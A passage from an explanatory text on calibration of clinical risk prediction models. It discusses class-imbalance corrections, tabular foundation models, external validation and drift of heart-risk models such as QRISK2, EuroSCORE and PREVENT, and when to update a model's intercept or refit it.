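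The simulations also compared two models. A simple model used one predictor and gave correct risks. An extended model added a second marker, which raised the AUC from 0.760 to 0.785, but its risks could be wrong, for example if two laboratories measured the marker differently. At a threshold of 30%, the simple model's net benefit was 46 per 1,000. The extended model's was 55 with correct risks, but 15 if its log-odds were 1 too high. At a threshold of 10%, the simple model's net benefit was 126 per 1,000. The extended model's was 130 with correct risks, but 110 if its log-odds were 1 too low. Errors of this size in the level of the risks outweighed the marker's small gain in ranking.

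The opposite mistake makes a new marker look more useful than it is. If researchers compare an old model, used as it stands, with an extended model fitted to their own patients, part of the apparent gain may come from the old model's miscalibration. Updating the old model first would make the comparison fairer.

The researchers chose the simulated range of −2 to 2, so it doesn't show how large the errors are in practice. An error of 1 in the log-odds turns a risk of 20% into 40%. Errors of roughly this size do happen, as ADNEX was off by 0.81 in the 894 women described earlier.

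### Balancing the training data

When an event is rare, a model that predicts no one will have it is nearly always right, which many people see as a problem with the data. Some developers respond by balancing the training sample until about half the people in it have the event, which causes a large error in the intercept. Undersampling discards people without the event at random, oversampling duplicates people who have it, and SMOTE creates artificial people who have it.

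van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues (2022), in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models*, tested all three with logistic regression. They simulated 24 settings, with event rates of 1%, 10% and 30%, between 3 and 24 predictors, and 2,500 or 5,000 people in the training data. They repeated each setting 2,000 times and tested the models on 100,000 new people.

Training on balanced data never raised the median AUC, and undersampling often lowered it. Balancing also severely damaged calibration, with median calibration intercepts of −4.5 or lower at an event rate of 1%, −2.1 or lower at 10%, and −0.7 or lower at 30%. These are close in size to the sampling corrections from the previous section, which are 4.6, 2.2 and 0.8. After balancing at an event rate of 1%, someone whose true risk is 1% gets a predicted risk of about 50%.

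Since the error is mostly a constant, an intercept update should remove it. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues re-estimated the intercept on the original, unbalanced training data with the offset model. On the 100,000 new people, the median calibration intercepts were between −0.07 and 0.03, except for standard logistic regression with 24 predictors after undersampling had left only about 25 people with the event and 25 without it. Piccininni, Wechsung and colleagues, in *Understanding random resampling techniques for class imbalance correction*, corrected for the sampling with a formula instead of re-estimating the intercept, and also got better calibration with the same AUC.

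Updating the intercept could not correct the calibration slope. SMOTE, and to a lesser extent oversampling, gave median slopes below 1. The slope was also often well below 1 when van den Goorbergh and colleagues combined undersampling with standard logistic regression. Balancing the data and then updating the intercept therefore gives, at best, the model that the original data would have given.

Balancing flags more of the people with the event at the usual cut-off of 50%, which is part of its appeal. In data on 3,369 premenopausal women with an ovarian tumour, 20% of them malignant, a logistic model trained on the original data found 31% of the cancers at that cut-off. Balancing raised this to 69% to 75%. Lowering the original model's cut-off to 19%, the event rate, had a similar effect and left the risks correct. The AUC was 0.79 to 0.80 with or without balancing. The balanced models had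 a negative net benefit at thresholds of 30% and above.

Logistic regression is a simple case, because its intercept and coefficients are separate. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2024), in *The harms of class imbalance corrections for machine learning based prediction models*, repeated the exercise with more flexible methods. They combined six learning methods with four ways of balancing the data, plus no balancing, giving 30 models, and simulated 2,000 data sets in each of 18 settings. The table gives median results at an event rate of 2%, with 8 predictors and 1,797 people in the training data, about 36 of whom had the event. A support vector machine looks for the boundary that best separates two groups. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones.

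| | AUC, original data | AUC, under-sampling | AUC, SMOTE | Slope, original data | Slope, under-sampling | Slope, SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.62 |
| Support vector machine | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 1.41 | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Random forest | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 1.18 | 0.48 |
| XGBoost | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

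Balancing again made most models overestimate risk. Carriero and colleagues then re-estimated every model's intercept on the same simulated people they used for testing, so every calibration intercept became exactly zero, but the slopes did not change. For XGBoost after SMOTE, the slope of 0.22 means that the predicted log-odds still differ between people about 4.5 times as much as they should, even though the average predicted risk is correct.

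The results for support vector machines and random forests partly contradict the earlier finding. Undersampling raised the AUC of the support vector machine from 0.71 on the original data to 0.84 and brought its calibration slope close to 1, so the model is well calibrated once it has a new intercept. However, plain logistic regression had the same AUC without any balancing. Undersampling also throws away most of the data, and Carriero and colleagues ask researchers to consider whether that is ethical for a small gain.

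The study by Carriero and colleagues also suggests that simulation results may not hold for real patients. In the simulated data, random forests trained with oversampling were often well calibrated, unlike the other balanced models. Carriero and colleagues then trained all 30 models on 976 real intensive care patients and tested them on 33,122 others. In this test, the random forest with oversampling overestimated risk, as did all the other balanced models.

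In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) checked whether the main result holds in real data. They retrained published and new models, with and without balancing, on ten clinical data sets totalling 605,842 patients. The median change in AUC was between −0.002 and −0.01, depending on the method, and the Brier score rose by 0.029 to 0.080. In a survey where 4% of adults had undiagnosed diabetes, undersampling left XGBoost's AUC at 0.83 but moved its calibration intercept from −0.20 to −3.42. Balancing improved the AUC by much in only one case, a random forest predicting low blood sugar in intensive care, where the AUC rose from 0.88 to 0.91 and the Brier score from 0.016 to 0.118. Andersen and colleagues did not test how well recalibration would have corrected these models.

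### Fitting a model to few patients

Even without balancing, a model fitted to a small sample can predict risks with the wrong average and spread. One proposed solution is a tabular foundation model, a large neural network trained in advance on millions of simulated data tables. A hospital gives the network its patients' data as a prompt, and the network returns a risk for each new patient without further fitting. Earlier tests of these networks' calibration used real patients, whose true risks are unknown.

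In *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, Ebrahim (2026) tested three such models, TabPFN-3.5, TabICLv2 and Mitra-v2, against known risks. Ebrahim registered the protocol, including the rules for calling one model better than another, in October 2026, before the main run. The main comparison was with FLIC, a penalized logistic regression. Its penalty keeps the coefficients from becoming extreme when there are few events, and a final step updates the intercept so that the average predicted risk equals the event rate in the training data.

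The main part of the study covered 48 settings, made up of every combination of three event rates (3%, 10% and 30%), four training set sizes (200, 500, 1,000 and 3,000 patients) and four forms of the true relationship between the eight predictors and the risk (linear, curved, with interactions and asymmetric). Ebrahim's main measure was the integrated calibration index, which is the average gap between the predicted risks and the calibration curve. Ebrahim calculated it from the true risks instead of from outcomes.

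On this measure, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 each matched FLIC within the registered margin in 44 of the 48 settings, and TabICLv2 did so in 40. But the margins were so wide that in 12 settings even the true risks counted as equivalent to FLIC rather than better.

The differences were clearest at an event rate of 3%, where a sample of 200 patients has only about six events. With so few events, FLIC's risks were much too extreme, with a median calibration slope of 0.53 in the linear setting. TabPFN-3.5 and TabICLv2 were better than FLIC in all four such settings, and Mitra-v2 was better in two. TabPFN-3.5 reduced the average gap by 0.5 to 0.75 percentage points, which is considerable when the average risk is 3%.

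With 3,000 patients, however, TabICLv2 was worse than FLIC. Its average predicted risk was about 2.4% instead of 3%, probably in large part because of a setting called the softmax temperature. TabICLv2's developers set it to 0.9, so the network divides every log-odds by 0.9 before converting it to a probability, which changes a risk of 3% to 2.1%. This division is an error in the slope, but when nearly everyone's log-odds are far below zero, it lowers almost every risk and so looks like an error in the intercept. In tests at an event rate of 10%, changing the temperature to 1.0 brought the slope close to 1.

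Ebrahim also measured how often a training sample produced a model with approximately the right average, calibration intercept and slope. The intercept had to be within 0.1 of 0 and the slope within 0.1 of 1. The table shows the share of samples of 3,000 patients that met this standard, as a range across the four kinds of relationship.

| Event rate | Expected events | FLIC, TabPFN-3.5 and Mitra-v2 | TabICLv2 |
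|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 90 | 35% to 50% | 1% to 3% |
| 10% | 300 | 63% to 78% | 8% to 13% |
| 30% | 900 | 75% to 83% | 29% to 39% |

FLIC often failed the standard even in the linear setting, where logistic regression has exactly the right form. Much of this is due to chance in the training sample. An intercept estimated from 90 events has a standard error of about 0.11 by Pavlou and colleagues' formula, so about a third of samples would fail the standard on the intercept alone. No method can avoid this error, because it comes from the sample itself.

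To see whether the results depended on the grid, Ebrahim drew another 1,000 settings at random, varying the number of predictors, their correlations and the AUC as well. The networks did better than on the grid, beating FLIC by more than one percentage point in 25% to 38% of the settings, mostly those with few patients and many predictors. They were never worse by that much. A statistical model of these results agreed with the grid results in only 12 to 15 of the grid's 48 settings. The grid always had eight predictors, so it probably missed the cases where the networks help most.

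### Recalibrating on 100 or 500 local patients

Ebrahim then updated FLIC and the three networks on a new sample of 100 or 500 patients, using an intercept update, logistic recalibration or isotonic regression. Isotonic regression is a flexible method that assumes only that the risk never falls as the prediction rises. The new patients came from the same population as the training data, so the updates only had to correct errors from the original fit.

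When those faults were large, updating on 500 patients reduced the gap. For FLIC fitted to 200 patients at an event rate of 3%, the average gap fell from 1.9 to 0.8 percentage points. For models fitted to 500 patients, an intercept update or logistic recalibration on another 500 made little difference. For models fitted to 3,000 patients, logistic recalibration on 500 increased the gap by 0.4 to 1.1 points, except for TabICLv2, where the increase was at most 0.5. Recalibration replaced an intercept and slope estimated from 3,000 patients with estimates from 500.

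A sample of 100 patients was usually too small for updating. All three updates, including the intercept update, worsened the calibration of models fitted to 500 patients. With TabPFN-3.5 at an event rate of 10%, logistic recalibration on 100 patients increased the gap from 1.5 to 3.5 points. A sample of that size has about ten events, so its event rate has a standard error of three percentage points, and the error carries over into every patient's predicted risk. Isotonic regression was the worst method at either sample size.

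An update can help more when the population changes. Ebrahim tested this on real patients, whose true risks are unknown, so the average gaps here are calculated from outcomes. In the International Stroke Trial, 80% of the British patients used for training were dead or dependent on others after six months, compared with 55% of the patients in other countries. In Norwegian hospital data on sepsis and related infections, the death rate was 4.9% in the training patients and 19% in the test patients, who met a stricter definition of sepsis.

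Every model's predictions still reflected the old level of risk. The median calibration intercepts were between −1.1 and −1.5 for stroke and between 1.2 and 1.5 for sepsis. The log-odds of the event rates differed by −1.2 for stroke and 1.5 for sepsis, so the predictors accounted for little or none of the change. Pretraining the networks on millions of tables did not prevent this.

Logistic recalibration on 500 local patients removed most of the error, reducing the average gap from between 20 and 22 percentage points to between 1.4 and 2.3 for stroke, and from between 12 and 14 points to between 2.5 and 3.3 for sepsis. Recalibrating on 100 patients helped less. In every stroke sample, a diagnostic procedure traced the misfit to the overall level of risk, which an intercept update can correct. Ebrahim treats the results on real patients as exploratory because the analysis departed from the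 registered plan, for example by dropping some planned checks.

Ebrahim recommends logistic recalibration on at least 500 local patients if the original sample was small or the population differs, and advises against it if the original sample was large and came from the same population. The number of events probably matters more than the number of patients. A sample of 500 would include about 275 events in the stroke data and 95 in the sepsis data, but only 15 where the event rate is 3%.

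## Validation of existing models in new places and later years

External validation means applying a finished model to people from another place or a later period. In the examples below, the models' ranking of people by risk usually worsens only modestly, but the predicted risks are often far too high or too low.

### Two heart-risk models in two million British patients

One of the largest of these tests compared two models that estimate a person's risk of cardiovascular disease over the next ten years. The Framingham equation came from the United States, and the National Institute for Health and Clinical Excellence (NICE), which advises the British health service, had adjusted it for British use. QRISK2 was developed from the records of British general practices. Collins and Altman (2012), in *Predicting the 10 year risk of cardiovascular disease in the United Kingdom*, applied both models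 to 2,084,445 patients at 364 other practices. Of these patients, 93,564 later had a first diagnosis of cardiovascular disease, such as a heart attack, angina or a stroke.

The Framingham equation, which covers only ages 35 to 74, overestimated men's risk by about five percentage points throughout that range. In women, its predictions rose in a straight line with age while the observed risks rose along a curve, so no single shift could have made them match. QRISK2's predictions were close to the observed risks except among the tenth of patients with the highest predictions.

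A new intercept would not quite have corrected the error in men. Lowering a risk from 10% to 5% takes a shift of −0.75 on the log-odds scale, but lowering a risk from 25% to 20% takes only −0.29. An intercept that was right for older men would have left younger men's predicted risks too high.

At the time, NICE defined high risk as a ten-year risk of 20% or more. The table shows how many of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 each model flagged at three cut-offs, and how many of those flagged had an event during follow-up.

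| Cut-off | Flagged by QRISK2 | Of whom had an event | Flagged by Framingham | Of whom had an event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 309 | 38 | 494 | 45 |
| 15% | 191 | 27 | 322 | 36 |
| 20% | 110 | 18 | 206 | 27 |

At the 20% cut-off, the Framingham equation flagged 96 more men than QRISK2, including nine more who had an event. These counts understate the ten-year risk, because half of the patients had less than six years of follow-up. Among all men aged 30 to 84, about 5% had a recorded event, but the estimated ten-year risk was 8.7%. If the same ratio applied to the extra 96 men, about 16% would have an event within ten years. That is below the 20% threshold, so treating them would do more harm than good on average.

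Collins and Altman also calculated net benefit, allowing for incomplete follow-up. At a 20% risk threshold, QRISK2's advantage was equivalent to finding five more cases per 1,000 men, or two more per 1,000 women, without treating any more people unnecessarily. The Framingham equation was no better than treating no one. Collins and Altman urged caution in using it without recalibrating it.

QRISK2 had some advantage because its developers had also used British general practice records. Cholesterol readings were missing for 78% of patients, and Collins and Altman used statistical estimates in their place.

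### Which model ranked the patients better

Van Calster and colleagues (2019) use this comparison to show that a well-calibrated model can be more useful than a competitor with a higher AUC. They give AUCs of 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for the Framingham equation, but in Collins and Altman's results the first figure is for men and the second is for women.

| Patients aged 35 to 74 | QRISK2 | Framingham |
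|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.771 | 0.750 |
| Women | 0.802 | 0.776 |

QRISK2 therefore ranked people by risk better among both men and women, and it was also better calibrated. The case shows that overestimating risk leads to overtreatment. It does not show that good calibration can make up for a lower AUC, though Models A and B showed this earlier.

To find 27 events, the Framingham equation had to flag 206 men, while QRISK2, with a cut-off of 15%, had to flag 191. QRISK2's better ranking therefore spared about 15 men from being flagged. QRISK2 flagged 110 men at a cut-off of 20%, and the remaining difference of roughly 81 men comes from the Framingham equation overstating men's risk by five points.

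### From Norway to Indiana

A model for testicular cancer had a different fault when it was tested at another hospital. After chemotherapy for cancer that has spread, surgeons often remove lymph nodes from the abdomen because the nodes may still contain cancer cells or teratoma, another kind of tumour. The operation brings no benefit if the nodes contain only benign tissue. Van Calster and Vickers built the model to predict benign tissue from five characteristics, including the size of the remaining mass and how much it had shrunk. They developed it on 150 patients at the Norwegian Radium Hospital and tested it on 315 patients at Indiana University Medical Center.

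In Norway, 52% of the patients had only benign tissue, compared with 27% in Indiana. The AUC was 0.85 in Norway and 0.77 in Indiana, but the Norwegian value is optimistic because the model had been fitted to those patients. The calibration slope in Indiana was 0.53, so the predicted log-odds differed between patients almost twice as much as they should have.

The model predicts the probability of benign tissue, so a flagged man can probably do without the operation. The decision threshold is the probability at which a doctor would leave the nodes in place. The model was worse than flagging everyone at thresholds up to 15%, and worse than flagging no one at thresholds from 65% to 90%.

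The low thresholds matter little in practice because they put too much weight on avoiding unnecessary operations. A threshold of 15%, for example, implies that an unnecessary operation is almost six times as bad as leaving a tumour in place. Most people's view would be much closer to a threshold of 80%, which implies that leaving a tumour in place is four times as bad as an unnecessary operation. At that threshold, doctors in Indiana would have done better to operate on everyone than to use the model.

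Van Calster and Vickers then corrected the risks using the smooth calibration curve, and the model no longer did harm at any threshold. They fitted and tested this correction on the same patients, so it would probably perform somewhat worse on new ones. Updating only the intercept would have left the risks too far apart.

A more recent model, for thyroid cancer that does not respond to radioactive iodine, had a larger error of the same kind. In *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification*, a random forest kept an AUC of nearly 0.90 at a new hospital. But its calibration slope was 0.30, and the number of patients who had the event was only 61% of the number it predicted.

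Calibration seems to suffer more when the new patients differ more from the original ones. In *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts*, Bertsimas, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied people who had surgery for bowel cancer that had spread to the liver, at six hospitals in the United States, Europe and Japan. They tested models from one hospital on patients from another and measured how much the two groups differed in their characteristics and outcomes. Larger differences were associated with worse calibration (rank correlation 0.61 among patients who had only surgery and 0.74 among those who also had chemotherapy). The same hospitals appear in many of the comparisons, so the evidence is weaker than the number of comparisons suggests.

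A good result at one outside hospital may therefore mean only that its patients resemble the original ones. Bertsimas and colleagues suggest that a hospital choosing among published models should prefer one from a place with a similar average outcome. In their data, models chosen this way were better calibrated and had a higher net benefit. But the hospital needs to know its own event rate to do this, and with that rate and its patients' characteristics, it could also update a model's intercept.

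### The same model in later years

Patients and treatments also change at a hospital that keeps using the same model. *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis, Lasko and colleagues, 2017) compared seven ways of building the kidney injury models for American veterans mentioned earlier, and tested each on nine later years. All seven models maintained their discrimination but overpredicted risk. The overprediction grew over time in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the random forest and the neural network.

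Davis and colleagues linked the growing overprediction mainly to changes in how many patients had kidney injuries, and the differences between methods to changes in how the predictors related to the outcome. They recommend updating models when calibration deteriorates quickly, instead of only on a fixed schedule of every year or two.

The calibration of EuroSCORE, a European model that estimates the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery, drifted much further. Surgeons in England and Wales performed more than 317,000 operations over the ten years to March 2011. Their patients' average age rose from 64.6 to 67.2, and the share having only a coronary bypass fell from 68% to 51%. The average predicted risk therefore rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, but the death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. By the end, the model predicted nearly three times as many deaths as occurred, though its AUC never fell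 below 0.79.

Hickey examined cardiac surgery models whose coefficients change as new data arrive. The intercept fell steadily as fewer patients died, and an intercept update would make the same change. The coefficients for poor function of the heart's main pumping chamber and for surgery on the aorta in the chest were also smaller than in a fixed model, while the coefficient for urgent surgery hardly changed.

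EuroSCORE II replaced the original model because of this drift. In *Dynamics in cardiac surgery*, van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2023) tested EuroSCORE II on 103,404 operations in the Netherlands, divided into three-month periods.

| Model | Patients and period | AUC | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury models | American veterans, 2003 to 2012 | Stayed near 0.75 | Overestimation grew as the event rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2% |
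| Original EuroSCORE | England and Wales, 2001 to 2011 | 0.79 to 0.85 | Observed-to-expected ratio fell from 0.76 to 0.37 |
| EuroSCORE II | Netherlands, 2013 to 2019 | 0.82 to 0.89 | Ratio between 0.50 and 0.95, with no substantial change over the period |

EuroSCORE II overestimated risk from the start of the Dutch data. The calibration intercept ranged from −0.81 to −0.02 and the slope stayed around 1, so most of the error was in the overall level of predicted risk. The model overestimated risk for every major type of operation, but by different amounts. For bypass surgery alone, about 1.0% of patients died against a prediction of about 1.5%, a shift of roughly −0.4 on the log-odds scale. For mitral valve surgery, about 4.7% died against a prediction of 5.8%, a shift of roughly −0.2. One new intercept for all operations would remove most of the error but leave a little in each group.

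Each three-month period included about 103 deaths on average, so chance gives the calibration intercept a standard error of about 0.1. The range that van Dijk and colleagues found is too wide to be due only to chance, but chance must explain some of the change from one quarter to the next. With 16 heart surgery centres in the country, an average centre would have about six deaths in a quarter and a standard error of about 0.4. A centre that updated its intercept every three months would mostly be adjusting for chance variation.

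Models sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to the patients. *Validation is not enough*, a 2026 study of clinical AI systems in use, reports that calibration worsened earlier and more than the AUC did. This was more closely associated with increases in missing inputs, data delays and changes in the available predictors than with changes in the patients or the event rate. If a laboratory result stops reaching a model, the right response is to restore it. A new intercept might correct the average predicted risk, but it would hide the fault.

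Calibration drift does not always affect decisions. For example, hospital models for sepsis and delirium have drifted in calibration without losing net benefit.

### The Pooled Cohort Equations and PREVENT

In 2013, the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association introduced the Pooled Cohort Equations, which use separate formulas by sex and race to estimate the ten-year risk of a first cardiovascular event. According to *Personalized Treatment of Patients with Coronary Artery Disease*, the data came from four American cohorts with more than 24,000 people, and later validations found that the equations significantly overestimated risk in modern populations.

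The American Heart Association introduced a replacement, PREVENT, in 2023, which leaves out race and includes kidney function. *Bridging the Gap in Racial/Ethnic Disparities* describes its data as covering 3.2 million adults between 1992 and 2022.

*Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* compared PREVENT with the Pooled Cohort Equations in 298,276 American patients. The c-statistics were similar in every racial and ethnic group, meaning the two models ranked people almost equally well. The calibration slopes of the Pooled Cohort Equations were well below 1 in all groups, while most of PREVENT's were close to 1. The paper interprets the low slopes as overestimation. That makes sense if the slopes came from plotting observed risks directly against predicted ones, but on the log-odds scale a low slope would show only that the predicted risks were too far apart.

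PREVENT's average predicted risk was also close to the observed event rate in a smaller American study. HealthDay's *Addition of CAC to PREVENT ASCVD Equations May Improve Predictive Utility* describes a study of 6,098 adults whose mean predicted risk was 6.4%, and 6% of them had an event within ten years.

Results elsewhere have been less consistent. The American College of Cardiology's *How Well Does the PREVENT Model Predict 10-Year ASCVD Risk* (2025) summarises a test in three American health systems. PREVENT was better calibrated than the Pooled Cohort Equations at Penn, but less well calibrated at Mass General Brigham and Mount Sinai. The researchers recommend evaluating and calibrating risk models locally.

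*Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models* tested PCE, PREVENT, and China-PAR (a model for the Chinese population) on 63,845 men and 15,652 women in China. The observed-to-expected ratios in the table come from the paper's reported percentages.

| Model | c-statistic, men | Observed-to-expected, men | c-statistic, women | Observed-to-expected, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
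| Pooled Cohort Equations | 0.675 | 0.65 | 0.735 | 0.85 |
| China-PAR | 0.685 | 0.82 | 0.738 | 0.52 |
| PREVENT | 0.685 | 1.29 | 0.737 | 1.03 |

The Pooled Cohort Equations, PREVENT and China-PAR had nearly the same c-statistics but differed in calibration. Chinese men had 35% fewer events than the Pooled Cohort Equations predicted and 29% more than PREVENT predicted. China-PAR, although developed in China, predicted almost twice as many events in women as occurred. PREVENT predicted about the right number of events in women but too few in men, so a hospital using it there would need a separate intercept for each sex.

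Missing data can cause underestimation too. Hong, Niu and colleagues (2026) evaluated PREVENT on patient records from Duke University's health system. Records often lack a blood pressure or cholesterol reading, which can be filled in with the median for people of the same race and sex. AJMC's *PREVENT Equations Show Strong CVD Risk Prediction in EHR Data* (2026) reports that this preserved the model's ranking of patients by risk but made it underestimate risk more than in patients with complete measurements. One likely reason is that the median replaces unusually high readings with ordinary ones.

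### How treatment changes the outcomes

Heart-risk models are also hard to judge because doctors use them to decide whom to treat. A doctor who sees a high predicted risk may prescribe a statin, a drug that lowers cholesterol. If the drug prevents a heart attack, researchers checking the model later will find a high prediction and no event, and the model will seem wrong.

*PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* looked for this effect in an American health care system. According to its abstract, researchers followed 193,885 adults without diabetes or cardiovascular disease from 2013 to the end of 2023, and 6,528 had an event. The c-statistics were 0.725 for the Pooled Cohort Equations and 0.723 for PREVENT. The Pooled Cohort Equations overestimated risk in the whole group. Among people who did not take statins, the equations' predictions were close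 to the observed risks, except in the tenth with the highest predictions, while PREVENT underestimated risk.

A doctor deciding whether to prescribe a statin needs to know the patient's risk without one. The older model came closer to that risk, even though it looks worse in a standard validation. PREVENT's data run to 2022 and include many years in which doctors prescribed statins widely, so its lower predicted risks may partly reflect that treatment.

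People who never take a statin are not a random sample, which weakens the comparison. Their doctors may have seen signs of low risk that the models leave out, which would make the observed risk in this group too low. But someone who has a heart attack before getting a prescription counts as untreated, while anyone who starts a statin must have stayed well until then. This would make the observed risk in the untreated group too high unless the analysis allowed for it.

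As an example of updating the intercept in these circumstances, suppose Model B's risks are correct, doctors treat everyone with a risk of 30% or more, and treatment halves the risk. They treat the 150 people in the high group, and 30 of them have the event instead of 60.

| Group | People | Predicted risk, and true risk without treatment | Observed event rate after treatment begins | Predicted risk after an intercept update |
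|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 150 | 40% | 20% | 29.5% |
| Middle | 250 | 10% | 10% | 6.5% |
| Low | 600 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1.6% |

The model predicts 100 events, but 70 occur. Its calibration intercept is −0.47, its slope is 0.67, and its AUC has fallen from 0.81 to 0.74. Its predicted risks are still exactly right for people without treatment, even though it appears to have deteriorated on every measure.

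An intercept update lowers the predicted total to 70, but it also lowers the high group's predicted risk to 29.5%, just below the threshold. The doctors then stop treating those 150 people, and 60 of them have the event. The updated model underestimates risk, and another update would restore the original intercept, so the doctors would start treating the group again. The first update also makes the middle and low groups' predicted risks too low, though these groups have not changed.

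Whether a lower event rate justifies a lower intercept depends on what caused it. If surgeons have become better at heart operations, updating EuroSCORE makes sense, because a patient deciding whether to have surgery needs to know the risk of dying under today's surgeons. If events have become rarer because the model prompted treatment, the updated predictions include the effect of that treatment, even though doctors will use them to decide whom to treat.

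In real data, a change in incidence usually reflects changes in both underlying risk and treatment. *Development and validation of QRISK3 risk prediction algorithms* explains that QRISK2's developers recalibrated it every year, partly to keep up with the declining incidence of cardiovascular disease. *Prioritising cardiovascular disease risk assessment to high risk individuals* notes that NICE recommended QRISK2 until May 2023. Less smoking probably explains some of the decline, and that part is a real reduction in risk for patients considering a statin. Wider statin use probably explains some of it too, and to that extent the annual update would understate the risk of leaving a patient untreated.

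Collins and Altman's comparison may contain a little of the same error. They excluded people who were taking statins at the start but not those who began later, and including the later group would make any model's predictions of untreated risk look too high.

### Harmful models that keep a good AUC

In the worked example, a useful treatment made a good model look worse, but a harmful treatment decision can also make a model look good. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hospital that wants to give less radiotherapy to people with advanced cancer because of its side effects, so it treats only those with the longest predicted survival. The model predicts survival from how fast the tumour grows, and patients with fast-growing tumours do worse. But those tumours also respond better to radiotherapy,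 so the hospital withdraws treatment from the patients who benefit most.

Suppose a hospital gave radiotherapy to 100 patients with fast-growing tumours and 100 with slow-growing ones. After six months, 40% of the fast group and 70% of the slow group were alive, exactly as the model predicts. The hospital now treats only patients with a predicted survival above 50%. Survival in the fast group drops to 20% because these patients no longer get radiotherapy. The slow group is still treated, although radiotherapy doesn't benefit it, and its survival stays at 70%.

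Twenty more people have died, and the model's calibration has changed. It predicted 110 survivors, but there were only 90. The AUC has still risen from 0.65 to 0.75 because the two groups now differ more. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would miss the change in calibration and conclude that the model had improved.

van Amsterdam and colleagues prove a general result about calibration in a simple setting with two groups of patients, where the old policy was to treat everyone or no one. Suppose a model is calibrated on the old data and, without any update, is still calibrated after doctors begin using it. Then, in each group, either the treatment stayed the same or it has no effect. The reason is that the same predictions cannot match two different sets of outcomes. In this setting, a model that stays calibrated has neither harmed nor helped anyone.

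This protection disappears if someone updates the model after doctors start using it. Logistic recalibration would change the predicted survival in the fast group to 20% and leave the slow group at 70%. The model would then be perfectly calibrated for the current patients, but patients in the fast group would still go without the treatment they need. The 20% prediction would also seem to confirm that treating them is pointless.

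The direction of a change in the AUC is informative only if one knows the earlier treatment policy and what the event is. In the same setting, suppose that doctors used to treat no one and now treat people at high risk of a bad outcome. A fall in the AUC then means that the treatment is working, and a rise means that it is harmful. If they used to treat everyone and now treat only those at high risk, the meanings are reversed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues simulated many versions of this setting in which treatment was beneficial on average. In some, using the model harmed patients even though its AUC rose by more than 0.1.

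These rules are hard to apply because real models use many predictors and doctors rarely follow a cut-off exactly. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a trial that randomly gives some caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of the other caregivers' patients. They also suggest predicting each person's risk under a particular treatment decision, such as not prescribing a statin, instead of under whatever care patients in the data received. Developers would need to know who received treatment, and a hospital would need the same information to tell whether a fall in its event rate is a reason to lower the intercept.

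## Studies comparing an intercept update with larger updates

Once a hospital knows that treatment does not explain a model's errors, it has to decide how much of the model to re-estimate. The options can be ordered by how many parameters they estimate from local patients' data.

| Update | What it corrects | Numbers to estimate, for a model with seven coefficients | Effect on ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
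| None | Nothing | 0 | None |
| Intercept update | The level of the risks | 1 | None |
| Logistic recalibration | The level and the spread | 2 | None |
| Refitting | The weight of every predictor | 8 | Can improve or worsen it |

The systematic review *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide* recommends simple recalibration when a model ranks people well but its predicted risks are wrong, and refitting when the ranking has to improve. It is harder to judge whether a hospital has enough patients to refit a model.

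### The cost of estimating more numbers

Refitting a model that is already right for the new patients still slightly improves its fit to the sample, through overfitting. The likelihood ratio statistic measures this improvement as twice the rise in the log-probability of the observed outcomes. Each parameter re-estimated unnecessarily raises the statistic by about 1 on average and makes predictions for patients outside the sample slightly worse.

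The loss per patient from estimation error halves when the sample doubles, but the loss per patient from leaving a real difference uncorrected stays the same. Larger updates therefore outperform an intercept update only when there are enough data, and how much is enough depends on how wrong the old coefficients are.

Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, compared all four options on the same data. Their score estimates the probability that an American high school student reported a suicide attempt in the past year, using 14 survey answers on subjects such as bullying and alcohol. They fitted it to the 2015 survey and applied it to the 2017, 2019, 2021 and 2023 surveys. The AUC stayed between 0.85 and 0.86 and the calibration slope between 0.99 and 1.01. The calibration intercept was −0.27 in 2017, −0.12 in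 2019, 0.03 in 2021 and −0.15 in 2023, so the score overestimated risk in three of the four years.

For each later survey, the researchers updated the score on samples of 250 to 4,000 students and tested it on students from other sampling areas, repeating this 50 times. A sample of 250 included only about 19 to 27 students who had reported an attempt. Refitting on a sample that small lowered the AUC by about 0.04 and gave a worse Brier score than leaving the score unchanged. The intercept update had a better AUC and Brier score than refitting in all 50 repetitions, in every year. Refitting still did worse when the researchers changed the strength of the penalty that keeps coefficients small.

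The next table shows how often each update on 1,000 students brought the calibration intercept within 0.1 of 0 and the slope within 0.1 of 1.

| Survey | Median attempts in the sample | Intercept update | Logistic recalibration | Refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 79 | 88% | 84% | 22% |
| 2019 | 101 | 80% | 76% | 54% |
| 2021 | 114 | 84% | 72% | 68% |
| 2023 | 103 | 76% | 66% | 70% |

The original score already met this standard in 2021, and updating its intercept on 1,000 students made it fail in 16% of repetitions. With 2,000 students, 157 to 225 of whom had reported an attempt, the updated score met the standard in 92% to 100% of repetitions.

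The comparison favours the intercept update because the slope was right in every survey, so the larger updates had little to correct. The comparison may also overstate the number of events an ordinary clinic needs, because the survey weights some students more than others. With those weights, 1,000 records held about as much information as 383 to 639 equally weighted ones.

### The closed testing procedure

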